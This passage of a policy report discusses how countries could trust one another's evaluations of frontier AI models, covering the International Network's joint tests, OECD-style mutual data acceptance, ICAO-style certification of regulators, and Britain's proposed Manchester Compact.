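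Much of the other repetition comes from a lack of trust. Suppose Japan required an outside assessment and its regulator received Larkspur's report. The regulator would have to trust that Larkspur's score measures what a Japanese evaluator would have measured, and that Larkspur did the work well and reported it honestly. Because the regulator can't open Larkspur's files or revoke its licence, it would also have to trust the American Under Secretary to do so when necessary. If the regulator were 90% confident on each of these three points, and its doubts were independent, it would be only about 73% confident in the report.

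The EU's AI Act lets organisations from countries that have an agreement with the EU do the work of notified bodies. But notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models, so this wouldn't help Larkspur.

### The International Network and its joint tests

Governments have made the most progress on trusting the test. The US commerce secretary launched a network of AI safety institutes in May 2024, and it first met that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement, but Kenya took the last of the initial places, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

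In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, and the members narrowed their focus to the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American institute also takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". That would make it awkward to turn the Network into a neutral global referee.

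The members have published three joint tests.

| Date | Leaders | What they tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | One open model on maths, reading and 14 languages | Small differences in setup changed the scores |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Two open models in ten languages, and one of them on hacking | Native speakers caught mistakes by automated graders |
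| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Agents on data leaks and fraud in nine languages, and on hacking | AI graders were too unreliable to replace people |

In the first test, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. Singapore scored it at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to how the software read the model's answers and how much the model was allowed to write. After the institutes debugged their code together, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

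The reading test was more troubling because there was no bug to fix. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States, which had put more work into its prompts, at 82.7. If the danger threshold had been 80, only the American score would have exceeded it.

For the second test, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes wrote 6,000 translated prompts. Human reviewers disagreed with the automated graders in several languages, especially those with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also reports that agreeing on prompts before the hacking tests saved time afterwards.

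The United States did not join the third test. Singapore's half gave two models 156 tasks in each language. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of them, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Those figures reflect competence as well as safety, because a model could also fail by doing a harmless task badly. Two other models graded the results and disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the models were too lenient, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

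The report contradicts itself on the hacking half of the tests, which Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran. The detailed analysis found that raising a model's temperature (the randomness of its answers) hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and the official summary repeats the mistake. A foreign regulator who read only the summary would have been wrong about both models. This error got through even though nine governments and EU bodies put their names to the report, so a regulator who relies on an evaluation from abroad should ask for the data as well.

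A country can take part in a joint test without being able to run one. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked up what each member did in three joint tests and found that the institutes leading a test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test, translated the material into Kiswahili and checked the answers, but the records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. They also don't show whether this was by choice. Adan and colleagues want every participant to get direct access to the models and lead part of the work.

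They also found no joint exercise after July 2025, though smaller groups have continued to test together. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks. An earlier joint test is closer to what a regulator would need. In 2024 the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Two authorities that share a test don't have to rely on each other's reports.

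The Network can't make anyone do this. Its best-practice document is only guidance, and no member has to accept another's results.

### China and other countries outside the Network

China is the most important absentee because it has leading developers. It signed a declaration on AI risks with 27 other countries at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. But it did not attend the second day, when Britain gathered a smaller group with "shared values", according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

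In September 2026, China joined the rest of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in backing an American framework for AI. The framework favors existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). A White House official had said beforehand that Washington would press members not to create new oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

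China's support for the framework doesn't mean it would accept American evaluations. The same week, a social media account linked to its state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). China itself proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, so it may object only to international bodies that its rivals run.

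India is also outside the Network. At the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI and said systems affecting life, security or public trust must be auditable. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* contrasts this with the US government's rejection of centralised international control. Countries outside the Network can also raise these questions at the United Nations, where the General Assembly will discuss responsible AI on 15 December and a larger dialogue is due in May 2027.

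### Mutual recognition

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one jurisdiction accepts evaluations supervised by another. Laboratory accreditors have a voluntary version. For instance, assessors from other countries visit Britain's accreditor, UKAS, and watch its staff inspect laboratories. If UKAS passes, the other accreditors treat its certificates as equal to their own, though regulators can still refuse them.

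For chemical safety tests, governments have given up that right. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, runs a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The OECD says that all its members and seven other countries accept one another's tests. Suppose a laboratory in Brazil tests a new pesticide on fish and the manufacturer wants to sell it in Japan. The system works in four steps:

1. The laboratory follows an OECD test guideline, so the Japanese authority knows what it measured.
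2. It also follows the OECD's rules of good laboratory practice, which cover how it organises, carries out and records its work.
3. A Brazilian monitoring authority inspects the laboratory.
4. Japan must accept the data and can't demand a repeat of the test.

The OECD also checks the inspectors by evaluating each national monitoring programme on site every ten years. It does this because it considers programmes of comparable "quality and rigour" essential to the system, according to its *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (2021). Ten years is a long interval even for chemicals, and the OECD postponed the visits due in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic.

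Japan would still decide for itself whether the pesticide is safe enough to sell. The EU's law on laboratory inspections makes the same distinction by excluding the interpretation of test results. Countries can also join for only some products, as Argentina has.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimated net savings of more than €309 million a year for governments and industry, up 75% since 2010. The estimate covers the OECD's whole environment, health and safety programme, although the organisation sometimes credits all the savings to Mutual Acceptance of Data. It also includes about €61 million from tests of biocides, which the earlier estimates left out, and the rise is about 40% without that amount.

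The rules of good laboratory practice were a response to fraud. In the 1970s, American investigators discovered that a large laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had made up safety data. The rules make it easier to prove that a laboratory did the test it described, but they don't improve a weak test.

An AI version could start with the Network's members, who would agree on a few shared tests and each supervise their own evaluators. Every year or two, a team from other members would inspect each supervisor and repeat some of the evaluations it had approved. The members would then have to accept one another's data but not one another's verdicts, so the European Commission could accept Larkspur's transcripts and still order a new filter for Heron. Automated tests of hacking are a sensible place to begin because the members have already run some together. Singapore's accredited testers of business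 applications might be recognized even sooner, since their work involves fewer secrets.

### Certification of jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would audit governments and leave them to regulate companies. It would set minimum standards, check whether a country's laws and regulators enforced them, and certify the country if they did. Members would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that AI developers need. The plan does not cover military AI.

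Under this plan, the international auditors would examine the American regulator and would never test Heron itself. They might ask whether the Under Secretary has enough skilled staff, re-performs evaluations and has ever restricted a licence. If the answers were bad enough, the United States would lose its certificate, and Heron's developer would lose foreign customers however careful it had been. The developer would then have a reason to lobby for a stronger regulator at home.

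Trager and colleagues partly modelled this on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited all its members' aviation regulators since 1999. Its auditors examine a country's laws, the regulator's staff and powers, and how the regulator licenses pilots, approves airlines and investigates accidents. ICAO publishes each country's score, which is the share of ICAO's requirements that the country carries out effectively. If a regulator creates an immediate danger by letting an airline operate below minimum standards, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and tells the other members. It makes the concern public if the country doesn't resolve it.

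ICAO can't fine a country or ground an aircraft, so the penalty comes from other governments. An audit in early 2015 found serious faults in how Thailand's regulator approved airlines. Within months, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published its concern in June, and in December the United States barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the country. Thailand set up a new regulator and checked its international airlines again. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025.

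The Thai case is good evidence that audits of states can work when other countries act on them. But a good score proves less than a bad one. The United States scored about 90%, far above the world average, and its regulator still failed to understand the system that brought down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. ICAO's auditors can check that a regulator has laws, staff and procedures, but they can't easily tell whether it would notice a new danger.

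### How well the two designs would suit AI

Around 1,000 new chemicals reach the market every year, so accepting foreign tests saves a lot of money. There are only a few large AI developers, in a few countries, and they would receive only about ten reports a year between them. Accepting foreign evaluations would save more in scarce staff than in money. If nine other authorities each used ten full-time staff to repeat all ten evaluations, the work would tie up 90 people.

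A harder problem with certification is that it puts the least pressure on the countries that matter most. Thailand gave way because its airlines needed to land abroad. If the United States failed an audit, other countries would have to give up Heron to punish it, and their own businesses might suffer more than Heron's developer. Suppose the developer earns $50 billion a year, 40% of it abroad. A ban by every other country would cost it $20 billion a year, but a ban by a few countries that provide 5% of its revenue would cost only $2.5 billion. The threat of a ban would work much better against a small country that tried to attract developers with weak rules.

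**Secrecy.** Foreign inspectors would want to see unredacted reports, and governments may refuse. The US directive that led Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline in June applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled them for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A similar order could shut out a foreign inspector mid-review. Inspectors could instead test supervisors and evaluators on models with planted abilities. A Japanese inspector could learn whether Larkspur finds a hidden hacking skill, and whether the Under Secretary's staff notice if it doesn't, without seeing anything of Heron.

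**Models that developers use internally.** An import ban can't stop a model that never leaves its developer. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. Mutual recognition also helps little, since a foreign regulator usually sees a report only when a company wants to sell something. Certification is better suited to the problem, because auditors could refuse to certify any country whose law ignored internal models. The import ban would then apply to the products that country's developers do sell.

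**Downloadable weights.** Once people have copied a model's weights, no country can recall them, so withdrawing the model's certificate doesn't stop people from using those copies. Both designs would need the evaluation to happen before release and to include fine-tuning, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. But any country can also test a downloadable model itself without the developer's permission, as the Network did with Llama. That country has less need to trust a foreign report, though it may learn of the danger too late.

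Some states profit from lenient evaluations, and mutual recognition can make this problem worse. Suppose ten countries accept one another's evaluations and each has an independent 5% chance of having a lax supervisor. There is about a 40% chance that at least one is lax (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a developer free to choose where to be evaluated would find it. The agreement should therefore let members repeat a random sample of foreign evaluations and stop accepting reports from a country whose results can't be reproduced. Requiring the developer's home country to supervise the evaluation would prevent shopping around, but a government that wants its own companies to win may be the most lenient supervisor.

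Under certification, leniency carries a trade penalty, but governments have to vote to impose it, and those that depend on American or Chinese technology may prefer not to fail either country. The United States and China would also be unlikely to trust each other's regulators, even certified ones. They would need evidence close to the highest assurance level, which is meant to work even against a party that is trying to cheat, and nobody can provide such evidence yet.

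The two designs can be combined. Friendly countries could start with mutual acceptance of data, which requires no new organisation, and add trade penalties later if developers began moving to countries with weaker rules.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, which he wants to name the Manchester Compact. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and he hopes its leaders will agree to the compact at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

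10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should stay in control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The remaining aim is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks".

The government has not yet explained who would choose the experts for independent checks, what they could see, or whether one country would have to accept another's findings. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before this month's G20 summit in Miami, and they may cover some of these points. The standards are unlikely to be binding, because AISI said in October that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

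Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which may be the most useful part of the plan. A country with no testers of its own could ask AISI to examine Larkspur's report.

Getting the whole G20 to agree will be difficult. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and the G20 backed his administration's lighter approach the same month. According to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, Burnham needs American and Chinese approval, few people know what form the compact will take, and he will probably avoid any big move in Miami and start private talks instead.

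The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the British government has also talked of a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that its technology secretary had named France, Germany and Canada in April as "middle powers" to work with on AI security. Such a group couldn't regulate Heron's developer at home, but it could set common conditions for selling Heron in its members' markets. If all members required 20 business days of testing with the safeguards off, and accepted a single report as proof, the developer would need to arrange only one evaluation and would have a good reason to allow it. That would take a firmer promise than the one in Burnham's list, since "can check" might mean only that experts may ask to check.
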